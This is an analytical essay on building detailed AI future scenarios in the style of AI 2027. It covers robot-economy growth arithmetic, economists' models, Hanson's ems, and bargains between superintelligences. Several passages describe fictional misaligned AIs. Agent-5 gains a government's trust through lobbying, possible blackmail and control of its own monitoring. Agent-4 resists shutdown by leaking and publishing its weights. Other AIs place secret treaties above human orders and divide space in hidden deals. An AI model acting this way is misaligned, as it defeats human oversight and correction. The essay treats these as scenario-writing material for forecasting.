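| Entry | End of 2030 | End of 2032 | End of 2035 |
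|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the AIs | Oversight Committee, which may keep it or give it up | The committee has split, and Congress can block changes to the AIs' rules | Congress has full control |
| World government | United Nations in name, American in practice | China withholds its contributions | China has a veto on space policy |
| China | Elected government, after a coup that AIs planned | Public inquiry into the 2028 deal | Owns part of what was the American share of space |
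| Secret terms of the 2028 deal | The White House knows them, and the ousted Chinese leaders suspect | Public | Still binding, because no order can override them |
| Robots in use | 40 million (invented) | 160 million | 1.3 billion |
| Public money | Basic income at home, aid abroad | Both grow at the same rate | Aid has grown more slowly since 2033 |
| Work | Makeshift government jobs for some | Private firms hire almost nobody | Most jobs exist because a law reserves them for humans |
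| Ageing | No treatment (invented) | Trials begin | Treatment on sale in rich countries |
| People living off Earth | A few hundred (invented) | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Phone advisers | Honest, except on certain topics | The 2028 deal is no longer a forbidden topic | The government publishes the full list of topics |

The 2032 column was different in the first draft, where the question of who controls the AIs comes up again in the election year. In 2028, the losing candidate had wanted Congress to have control. *AI 2027* argues that if the committee is split, the AIs won't serve only one side and Congress can have real influence. The draft follows this argument, and the committee agrees to share control after a calm election. The world government wants to be popular and many of its citizens want a stake in space, so in 2032 it opens a land registry for the solar system and gives every adult on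 Earth an equal claim. This settles a question that *AI 2027* left open.

The problem appears in the second step. In 2034 the first claim-holders' mining machines reach asteroids that belong to DeepCent-2, the misaligned Chinese AI, under the secret part of the 2028 deal. The machines run on treaty chips, and the AI on those chips puts the deal above any human order, so they refuse to dig. The scene works well, but the land registry also runs on treaty chips. Its computers would have refused to record those claims two years earlier, so the calm 2032 of the first draft could not have happened.

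The correction therefore belongs in the first step. The registry opens in the spring of 2032 and rejects every claim to certain asteroids. Reporters ask why, and by the summer the secret terms are public. Safer-4 had reported them accurately to the White House in 2028, when the current President was Vice President. He loses the election in November. The committee splits over who is to blame. China's new government learns what its predecessor's AI gave away and who in Washington knew, and stops paying into the world government.

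The second step then needs a new plot. A negotiation from 2033 to 2035 replaces the mutiny in the asteroid belt, and the Americans give up part of their own share of space in exchange for peace, assuming the deal lets them. The correction also changes the 2032 entries for the world government, China, the secret terms and the phone advisers, and it makes the history of the transfer of control to Congress much angrier. In a tabletop exercise, whoever played DeepCent-2 would probably have found the mistake in the first round by asking what had happened to its property.

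Even the corrected table is tame compared with *AI 2027*. It is useful because each entry has a cause in the column to its left or in another row, which lets a reader who disagrees find where the disagreement starts.

### How the method fails

An early mistake can change how a scenario ends. In Dean's scenario, China mass-produces chips of roughly 2020 American quality on its own machines in late 2027, and masters the most advanced kind of chipmaking equipment in early 2031. After writing this, he talked to experts and came to think these dates were too early. He now puts them closer to his 30th percentile than his median. In the slow version of his story, China wins because its chip output overtakes the West's in early 2034. It has superintelligence by June 2035, only four months before the United States. If later chips delayed China's AI by half a year, the United States could win instead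 and get most of the galaxies.

Smaller errors also remain when there is no single table to check against. China ends up with 95% of the galaxies in Dean's summary but 90% in the story. He also combines a 55% labour participation rate with 10% unemployment and concludes that 45% of working-age Americans have a job. The figure should be 49.5%, because unemployment is a share of the labour force, not of everyone of working age. Such errors are unsurprising in three days' work, and Dean says he is posting a rough version, but anyone who builds on the story will inherit them.

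Authors also steer towards a plot they like. In the fast version of Dean's story, the AI loves humans as the boy in *Toy Story* loves his toys, then gets bored, leaves for the stars and eventually throws the toys out. Kokotajlo commented that Dean had not explained why an AI's life should follow a human childhood, or why it gets bored at all. He suggested that an AI that learns from very little data, as people do, might have unstable goals, and that its values could be unrecognisable after a century's worth of experience in less than a year. This explanation hardly changes the ending, but a writer could use it to work out what people in the next period would notice first.

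Kokotajlo and Lifland, who ran the workshop where Dean first tried the exercise, offered participants a test that helps a little with this. The writer imagines a critic who calls the story implausible, and asks the critic for a change that would make it more plausible without making it less detailed. If the critic has none, the story passes. The test works well for removing events included only for effect. It cannot show that a story is likely, because every equally detailed alternative may be just as unlikely.

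Missing causes are harder to notice when each step covers a longer period. *A History of the Future* covers the 2030s in one part, arranged by theme, and one reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that AIs keep improving at unprecedented speed, but people stop noticing because by then hardly anything is limited by a lack of intelligence. That may be a good answer, but the story had not made it clear. He also acknowledged that the companies, which dominate the 2020s, go unmentioned in the mid and late 2030s. If he had kept a yearly table with a row for the companies, he would have had to say whether governments had absorbed them or, as another reader expected, they had absorbed governments.

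The yearly steps at the end of *AI 2027* have a similar weakness. By April 2028 in the slowdown ending, almost a million AI researchers are working at forty times human speed, so each does forty years of thinking in a yearly step, which is more than any writer can follow move by move. A workable rule is to split a step whenever an important human actor would have had time to respond twice, and to record each AI's goals at the start of the step and what it had by the end.

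## Setting the quantities: growth, robots, energy and income

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A writer describing 2040 has to decide how fast that number grows. If production doubles every year, twelve doublings multiply it by 4,096, to about 4.1 billion robots a month by the end of 2040. That is roughly one new robot for every two people on Earth every month. If production doubles every two years, it reaches 64 million a month, and there is about one robot in existence for every four people.

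*AI 2027* bases its growth rate on a few comparisons. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, though a few fast-developing countries have doubled theirs in under ten. A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. In the scenario, growth becomes about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than before, or about 32 times, which cuts the doubling time from twenty years to between seven and eight months. The robot economy would need a year to double on its own. Trade with the human economy can explain the shorter time, but according to a note, this trade helps most in the robot economy's early stages. One year is therefore the better figure to use for the 2030s. The shorter doubling time would give about half a trillion robots a month in 2040.

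The scenario's descriptions don't always fit these rates. In the race ending, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. At either doubling time, factories would have made only about 40 million robots by then, or roughly one per square kilometre if spread over a tenth of the ocean. To put even a hundred robots on each of those square kilometres, the economy would have to double about every two months. Anyone extending this ending has to change either the growth rate or how much of the ocean the robots fill.

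By the same arithmetic, the worked example's invented starting figure of 40 million robots at the end of 2030 is too low. In the slowdown ending, robot production is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028. If production then doubled every year, it would yield about 80 million robots by the end of 2030, so the robot row should start at twice its present value.

### Energy, materials and parts

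The table below checks the 2040 figures against physical supply. It assumes that a robot weighs 60 kg and draws 0.5 kW on average, and that none are scrapped. Scrapping would barely change the first column, because when the total doubles every year, half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old. For comparison, the world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts, and makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel.

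| End of 2040 | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Robots made per month | 4.1 billion | 64 million |
| Robots in existence | 71 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Power they draw | 35 terawatts, ten times present electricity generation | 1.1 terawatts, just under a third of it |
| Material used per year | 2.9 billion tonnes, about 1.6 times present steel output | 46 million tonnes, about 2% of it |

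The first column is startling but physically possible. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight supplies it to the Earth's surface. Solar farms could supply 35 terawatts, but at a typical yield of 10 watts per square metre of land, they would cover 3.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than India. A description of 2040 has to say where they are. It also has to allow for the factories that build the robots and the datacentres that control them, since the 0.5 kW covers neither. If yearly doubling continued, the robots would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface by about 2052, so growth must slow or move beyond the planet by then.

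Materials would be easier to supply than parts. Even if the robots were solid steel, steelmakers could supply robot factories and their other customers by growing about 8% a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the first component to run out would be the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If all the robots in the first column were humanoid, factories would need to make about 100,000 times as many reducers as they do now.

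Denain and Rivière also give reason to think the starting figure comes too early. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. *AI 2027* has twelve million robots a year two years earlier. Part of the gap exists because *AI 2027* also counts self-driving vehicles and new kinds of machine tools as robots. The rest comes from different assumptions about who manages production. Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and managers, who need six to nine months to build a factory in China and usually two years or more in the West, though they can refit a car plant in six to ten months. In *AI 2027*, superintelligences convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War.

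A slow start matters less than a longer doubling time. Suppose production reaches only 5 million a year at the end of 2030, about a tenth of what yearly doubling from 2028 would give. If it then doubles every year, it reaches each later milestone a little over three years late. Changing the doubling time from one year to two divides the 2040 figure by 64. One participant in Asterisk's magazine debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects growth at least that slow, with ten to twenty years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. With a prototype in 2028, the billionth robot would arrive between 2038 and 2048. The two-year column reaches a billion in late 2038, near the early end of that range.

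### The growth equation

If machines do all the work, one equation connects the doubling time to things a writer can describe:

g = sA − δ

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. A is the machines' yearly output divided by their value, which Trammell and Korinek describe as the number of machines a machine can build per year. K machines produce AK in a year, of which sAK becomes new machines. In the same year, δK machines wear out. Subtracting δK from sAK and dividing by K gives g.

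An economy needs a continuous growth rate of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to double in a year. If owners reinvest half the output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, A, the yearly output per unit of capital, has to be (0.69 + 0.1) / 0.5, or about 1.6. In a rich economy today, capital is worth roughly three years' output, so A is about 0.33. At the same rates of reinvestment and wear, that gives growth of 6.5% a year and a doubling time of nearly eleven years. Yearly doubling therefore requires each dollar of capital to produce almost five times as much as it does today.

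Part of that gap arises because today's capital includes houses and offices, which build nothing. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers American manufacturing alone. In 2022, $5.4 trillion of capital there produced $2.6 trillion of value, which makes A about 0.48. (The note gives these figures in billions, but they must be trillions.) Forethought takes this to suggest a doubling time of about two years, which holds only if owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. With s at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, doubling takes five years. Forethought then argues that superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and that the gains from running factories day and night would outweigh the labour costs it had ignored. Doubling every year with half the output reinvested would require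 A to be 3.3 times as large, which is in the upper half of that range.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) has better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast a fully automated version of these industries could copy itself without any new technology. It could do so roughly once a year if almost all output goes back into production, and once every 20 months if half does. In the equation, with a tenth of machines wearing out each year, 20 months corresponds to an A of about 1.0. To double yearly while people consume half the output, the machines would have to be about 50% more productive than in Binder's calculation, a modest improvement for superintelligent engineers.

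The doubling time is longer than the time a robot takes to pay for itself. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. Forethought assumes a $100,000 robot and gets five months. But that $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which manufacturers normally spread over many years. An economy that doubles its robots every few months has to double its factories as well, so Forethought raises its estimate of the doubling time to about a year.

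If robots become cheaper to make, A rises and growth speeds up. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three. Starting from yearly doubling at the end of 2028, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. These times add up to six years, so the number of robots would become infinite at the end of 2034. If it takes five doublings, this happens at the end of 2038. Something has to stop the acceleration before then. As a guide to how fast growth could get, Forethought notes that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. A scenario with steady yearly doubling until 2040 therefore assumes that something keeps growth from accelerating, and the writer should say what.

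### What slows growth down

Work that only people can do could limit growth. Binder describes an economy where humans still have to handle one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 can move to the remaining one, so output can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. If a writer decides that they haven't, perhaps because the law reserves those tasks for humans, growth from about 2033 is limited by how fast people get better at the remaining work or customers learn to do without it. The limit comes sooner if workers refuse to move.

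A scarce input slows growth more when it earns a larger share of income. Trammell and Korinek add an input in fixed supply, which they call land, to an economy where machines do the work. Over the long run, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. Today labour is also more or less fixed, and labour and land together earn about two thirds of income, so technological progress of 2% a year gives growth of about 3%. Once machines replace labour, only land is fixed. The same 2% progress would then give growth of 40% a year if land earned 5% of income, doubling output in under two years, but only 10% a year if land earned 20%.

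Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, which favours fast growth. But the formula assumes that this share stays constant, which means producers can always replace some land with machinery. If an input has no good substitute, its share rises towards 100% and it eventually stops growth. Binder doubts that minerals will stop growth, since mining is only about 1% of output and can become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. He does expect cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would harm the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. So whether the world has 71 billion robots or two billion in 2040 could depend on whether governments let factories burn coal in the early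 2030s.

The early years are also slower than the equation suggests, because today's factories are not the kind this growth needs. According to Binder, total production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might work in factories.

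That fits badly with the slowdown ending, in which poverty has already disappeared by 2029. Factories would have made about 50 million robots by the end of that year. Even if each did the work of three people, they would add only about 4% to the world's labour force, so something else must have ended poverty. Governments could have shared existing output more evenly, or AIs could have made human workers far more productive, which is the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. The note supposes that AI instructions make each manual worker twice as productive and that better organisation triples the output of firms. If displaced office workers also double the manual workforce, physical output rises about tenfold. Both endings already show AIs telling factory workers exactly what to do, so this explanation needs no new events, although a rough estimate is weak support for tenfold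 growth in a year or two.

### What the models and surveys say

In the growth equation, the writer has to choose how much people reinvest, but Epoch AI's GATE model calculates it. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which anyone can run online. The user sets inputs such as the returns on research spending, how easily AI can substitute for human work, the cost of building capacity quickly, and the computing power that full automation would require.

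The model then runs in a loop of three parts. The first converts investment in chips and research into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers. The third calculates how much the economy produces with these workers, the remaining human labour and other capital. Some of that output goes back into AI, and the loop starts again. The model produces yearly figures for growth, consumption, investment, automation and the split of computing power between training AIs and running them.

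According to Cunningham's draft comparison of published estimates, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), GATE reaches growth of 30% a year by 2035 with its default settings. GATE also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion, which is more than a fifth of world output and far above actual investment. The model sets investment at the level a benevolent planner would choose, with perfect foresight unless the user switches on uncertainty, but real investors know less than the planner and have different goals. Cunningham quotes GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

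*GATE* lists many omissions from its model. The model has no separate robot industry because it treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, and it adds no new kinds of work as old ones disappear. It leaves out shortages of training data, technological progress outside AI, and people's choices between work and leisure. Displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Because one planner makes every decision for one representative consumer, the model cannot show who owns the machines. It is more useful for checking whether a writer's growth and investment figures are compatible than for choosing them.

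Two studies from 2026 give much lower numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's economic and policy research arm, compares three scenarios for the United States. By 2030, AI makes GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would otherwise be. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, but wages in other jobs are 34% higher because builders and electricians are still scarce. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, and stops in 2030 largely for that reason, so a writer could use it only for the last years before the robots arrive.

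The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists about 2030 and 2050. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5%, compared with 2.5% overall. For 2050, their 80% ranges for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by then, down from 62.6% in 2025, and the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth.

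| Source | Period | Growth figure | Do robots do physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | From 2028 | Robot economy doubles in a year or less | Yes |
| Binder | After AGI, no dates | Doubles in 20 months with half reinvested | Yes |
| Forethought | After AGI, no dates | Robots double in about a year at first, later in days or weeks | Yes |
| Trammell and Korinek | Long run, no dates | More than ten times present growth, with land earning 5% | Yes |
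| *GATE* | To 2035 | 30% a year with default settings | Not treated separately |
| Korinek and colleagues | To 2030 | 15% a year in the extreme scenario | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2030 and 2050 | 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario | Yes |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because they depend on different assumptions. Binder and the economists disagree most sharply, although both consider a world with very capable robots. If Binder's machines are as productive as he says, growth of 3.5% would mean that people reinvest only about 13% of output, and he thinks competition between companies and countries would push them to reinvest far more. The economists' reasons for expecting slow growth include gradual adoption, shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and political instability. Some add that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth, but this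 argument is weak because no country has been able to manufacture its workers. The argument about adoption is stronger, because the survey's scenario describes what robots can do in 2030 and not how many of them exist, but it has less force by 2050. A writer who wants 3.5% growth in a world full of capable robots should explain who is stopping people from building more.

### Who owns the machines and who buys the output

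Everything an economy makes is somebody's income, and somebody has to buy it. Suppose almost all income in 2040 comes from machines. Out of every 100 units of output, their owners might reinvest 50 and consume 10. The state takes the other 40 in tax, spends 15 on itself and public services, and pays out 25 as basic income. These numbers are invented, but they add up to 100. A world in which owners reinvest 80% of output while ordinary people consume half of it is impossible, because those uses total 130% of output.

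The accounts also have to balance over time. If the basic income takes 25% of output in 2029 and then stays at the same level per person while output doubles every year, after eleven years it takes about 1/8,000 of output. Nobody is poorer than before, but the people who live on it receive almost none of what the new economy produces. To keep its share, the basic income has to double every year too, and voters or legislators have to keep approving the increases.

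Higher taxes may not help recipients for long. Suppose the state raises the basic income from 25% to 35% of output and owners respond by reinvesting 40% rather than 50%. With A at 1.6, the economy then doubles every 15 months instead of every 12. Recipients are 40% better off at first, but after about two years they would have had more with the smaller share of a faster-growing economy. If owners cut their own consumption instead of reinvestment, the state can raise the basic income without slowing growth. Politicians in the 2030s could fight over this trade-off every year. Military rivalry would push them towards reinvestment because, as Binder points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

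The state also has to be able to collect the tax. If the owners can move production to a country that taxes less, or to the seabed, collecting the 40% in the example would depend on treaties. Binder also sees a political danger in relying on the tax. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers who can tax machines and send drones to war don't need citizens for either, so full automation could make every state resemble a petrostate.

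Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey were split on a universal basic income, with 37% in favour and 38% opposed, and 46% opposed a tax on computing power. Retraining was their favourite policy, with 72% support, but even in the rapid scenario they expected it to raise the share of adults in the labour force by only one percentage point. It would help even less once machines can do nearly every job.

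Some people would still earn wages. If wages rise tenfold while output rises 4,096-fold, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 0.15%, so workers can be well paid even when wages are a tiny share of total income. It is unclear whether wages would rise. Trammell and Korinek find that they stagnate if robots are perfect substitutes for people, but rise if robots are even slightly imperfect substitutes, because machines become so plentiful. Wages can also fall if equipment that human workers would have used goes to better robots instead. The review mentions childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI as work that people might still pay humans to do.

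When robots replace workers, the income that went to wages goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. This answers a common objection, that growth would run out of customers because people without wages could not afford what the robots make. A temporary slump is harder to rule out, since people who lose their jobs spend less before any new payments reach them, which puts other people out of work. This gives a writer good grounds for including a recession in 2029, though Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this kind of feedback.

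In the other version, people have enough money but run out of things to want. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting the mansions and round-the-clock personal care that people might want once they became cheap. At $30,000 each, the twelve million robots a year of late 2028 are worth about 0.3% of world output. If the robot economy as a whole produces 1% of world output at that point, doubles every year, and sends half its output to consumers, a rough calculation suggests it would supply them with ten times today's world output around the end of 2039.

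So the objection matters little for a world set in 2035, but it matters for one set in 2045. By the start of that year, the consumers' half would be more than 300 times today's world output, and it is hard to imagine what eight or nine billion people would do with it. Factories can go on buying from one another, as they mostly do in both endings, but if humans are in charge, some people must want what the factories ultimately produce. Rival governments might want weapons, or settlers might want cities on Mars. In the race ending, Consensus-1 wants the resources for itself and needs no human customers. In the slowdown ending, growth should slow in the 2040s unless the writer can say who wants the extra output.

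## Describing societies run by machines smarter than their authors

Whether growth slows in the 2040s depends on who wants the extra output, and that depends on who makes the decisions. In both endings of *AI 2027*, AIs are planning most of the important decisions by 2029. This is a problem for forward writing, in which the author works out what each actor would do next. An author can imagine being a president or a factory owner much more easily than being Agent-5, whose collective gets through a century of experience in the first half of 2028. To predict Agent-5's moves reliably, an author would have to be about as good a strategist as it is.

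An author who can't predict what a superintelligence will do may still be able to predict the result, just as a spectator can predict that the stronger chess player will win without knowing the moves. This fails if the players are equally strong, or if nobody knows what the stronger one wants. A writer describing 2045 often has both problems, because the scenario contains several superintelligences whose goals the writer made up.

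To describe a society run by machines smarter than they are, some authors give the AI less ability than it would probably have, and others choose a kind of machine mind that social science already covers. Others work out what rival AIs would agree to, or look for conditions that would last almost whatever happened.

### Giving the AI less ability than it has

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, Agent-5 has to win the American government's trust within about two months, and it does so through ordinary office politics and lobbying. It gives officials better and faster advice than anyone else can. It mentions that a senator is interested in something and might support their agenda in return. Many of these officials already believe Agent-5 can be trusted, and it supplies evidence for that belief while they worry about voters, jobs and China. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only if it is extremely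 sure that nobody will find out. *AI 2027* leaves out stranger forms of persuasion, such as typing a message that makes a general betray his country, because it treats them as possible but uncertain even for a superintelligence. Many readers would also object to them.

If an AI with modest political skill could reach Agent-5's position in *AI 2027*, a far more skilful one could too. *AI 2027* even claims that its story would make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems generous, because no lobbyist has ever advised a whole government for hours a day while designing much of the system that monitors him. The story needs little persuasive skill because it puts Agent-5 in an extraordinary position. The question for a sceptical reader is therefore whether officials would let an AI into that position, which is a question about people and much easier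 to argue about than the AI's skill.

The safety margin supports only the conclusion that the AI could reach its goal. A more capable AI might get there sooner and by another route, so the dates and visible events in the story could still be wrong. The margin also disappears when two superintelligences oppose each other, because underestimating both could favour either one. It also cannot support a claim that something is beyond an AI's abilities. For example, if dissidents in 2045 escape the slowdown ending's surveillance system by passing paper notes, the plot depends on the system failing to find them, so underestimating the system makes the story less plausible.

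### Applying economics to copied minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, mostly avoided the problem by writing about machines that think like people. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that the first machines to broadly replace human workers are emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. Hanson argues that existing social science should apply to ems because their minds are human. He then works out what would follow from the main differences between ems and people, which are that ems are easy to copy and can run at different speeds.

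Wages show how the method works. Suppose an accountant's work sells for $40 an hour, and running a copy of her costs $4 an hour in hardware and electricity (both figures are invented). Whoever makes another copy gains $36 an hour. As more copies are made, the price of the work falls until it reaches about $4 an hour and another copy is no longer profitable. Ems therefore earn little more than it costs to run them. An em slightly slower than its rivals cannot cover its costs, so employers choose copies of the best few people in each trade. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Copies of the same person form a clan, which shares a reputation and vouches for its members.

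Speed affects where ems live. An em running a thousand times faster than a human experiences a millisecond as a second. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so an em talking to a colleague 150 km away would experience a delay of at least a second before each reply. Ems who work together need to be close, so Hanson expects them to crowd into a few very dense cities.

Many critics reject Hanson's premise that brain emulations will arrive before newly designed AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, expect the reverse, and in *AI 2027* robots scan human brains only after the takeover. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5–10% of the way to human ability, which suggested that AI built without copying brains would take centuries. Progress since 2016 has made that estimate very hard to defend. He can still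 reply that a scenario can deserve careful study without being the most likely, but this does not help someone starting from *AI 2027*.

Critics also doubt that ems would stay human, since employers would want to edit them. Hanson replies that brains are too complicated to redesign quickly. He expects his em era to last only a year or two by the calendar, and thinks engineers could make only small changes in that time. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be possible to modify emulations to serve an institution more wholeheartedly. They also point out that people care about themselves in particular, so copies of one person could conflict, each wanting its own happiness. That would weaken Hanson's clans. Governments might also stop wages from falling so far. Hanson assumes weak regulation, because every place that could host ems would have to cooperate to keep wages up.

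Some of Hanson's steps still work if *AI 2027*'s AIs replace ems. Wages for work that AIs can do fall to the cost of running them if many owners compete. This argument fails if a single committee decides how many copies exist. The point about distance holds for any fast minds that need quick replies from one another. The clans do not carry over, because they depend on copies having a human sense of who they are. Hanson's method also gives more detail about the machines than about ordinary people, who in his book have mostly retired and live on their investments.

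### Bargains between AIs

When several powerful AIs exist, a writer can ask what each would get without an agreement, what each wants, and why it would believe the others' promises. This doesn't require working out anyone's strategy. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4's side is stronger than DeepCent-2's and therefore gets most of the resources in space. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) uses similar reasoning but gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and has Agent-4 resist being shut down.

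In Veld's story, Agent-4 expects trouble and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy joins forces with DeepCent's AI, later called Deep-2. Agent-4 publishes its own weights, the numbers that define the model, after the US government has it shut down, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It tells dozens of leaders that its real offence was refusing to be a tool of American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions and offers other countries a share of 15% of its AI computing power, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4 anyway.

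In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over, and they know they will lose their edge as the American AI, Elara-3, improves. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of everything else.

| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | Veld |
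|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, aligned, and DeepCent-2, misaligned | Elara-3, aligned, against Agent-4 and Deep-2, both misaligned |
| Division | One new AI pursues both sets of goals | Most of space to Safer-4's side, the rest to DeepCent-2 | 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to the United States and its allies |
| What governments believe | The new AI serves everyone | Washington knows the terms, Beijing knows only the peace treaty | Washington knows the terms, other governments know only the arms treaty |
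| Humans afterwards | Dead by the end of 2030 | Settle the solar system | Settle their quarter of space |

In Veld's version the weaker side gets three quarters of space. He explains that Elara-3 hates the destruction a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are much more willing to gamble. To an AI that values space in proportion to the amount it gets, a 10% chance of everything is worth the same as a guaranteed 10%, so any offer above that is better. If war did no damage and the American side would win everything the other 90% of the time, accepting a quarter would make sense only if a quarter of space were at least 90% as good as all of it. A war would also kill many people, which makes the deal easier to defend. Even so, a slightly more stubborn Elara-3 might have kept most of space, as Safer-4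 does.

The deal also needs an enforcer, because each AI would break it as soon as it could win alone. Veld uses Consensus-1, borrowed from *AI 2027*, as the enforcer. Making enough chips for it takes nearly a year, and for the first few months governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. This assumes that rival AIs can design a successor together and check its goals. Even Veld's AIs are not entirely confident that they have succeeded.

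Veld was surprised that such a different 2027 led to nearly the same ending. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. It is weak evidence about the world because the two scenarios share an idea and some contributors. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped Veld choose the events. Veld also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into an attempted takeover and a world war. He wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because that was easier to model.

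Kokotajlo likes the scenario but finds its pattern of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He still takes the pattern seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. He writes that the United States might also have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He also admits that, as Harms complained, it was a flaw in *AI 2027* for Agent-4 to accept its shutdown without a fight.

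Some of Veld's general reasoning will be more useful for the 2030s than his plot. The truth helps an aligned AI when someone investigates it, and the AI can expect help from humans. A misaligned AI can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence, and it doesn't have to ask permission. Governments advised by Elara-3 get better at pursuing their own interests, while those advised by Agent-4 or Deep-2 get steadily worse. A writer could use this to decide which countries are badly governed in 2035 without inventing clever plans for an AI.

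### Institutions that could last for millions of years

A writer can also look for institutions that would survive most events. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They consider a feature of the world locked in once the range of its likely long-run outcomes becomes much smaller. They mostly discuss AI of roughly human ability, because they understand it better than superintelligence and don't think their argument requires anything smarter.

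Governments have fallen in the past because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured people with different values, or soldiers or citizens rebelled. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials would not grow old. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers would not have to worry about the army changing sides. New technology could still favour people with different values, but their advantage would have to be enormous for them to overtake a power that already had almost everything.

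The institution also has to preserve its purpose. A written constitution cannot cover questions its authors never thought about, but an institution could store whole minds, human or artificial, and ask them. Extra copies protect the stored data. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03% chance of error, and a vote among five has about a 0.001% chance. Keeping the copies in different places prevents an earthquake from destroying them all. Redundancy can also protect calculations, and it only increases the length of a calculation from w steps to roughly a multiple of w log w.

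None of this prevents a mind from changing its values as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each difficult question. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and let them argue before they vote. It could regularly reset the AIs that do everyday work and have less experienced copies supervise them. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, a sufficiently cautious institution could ban it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

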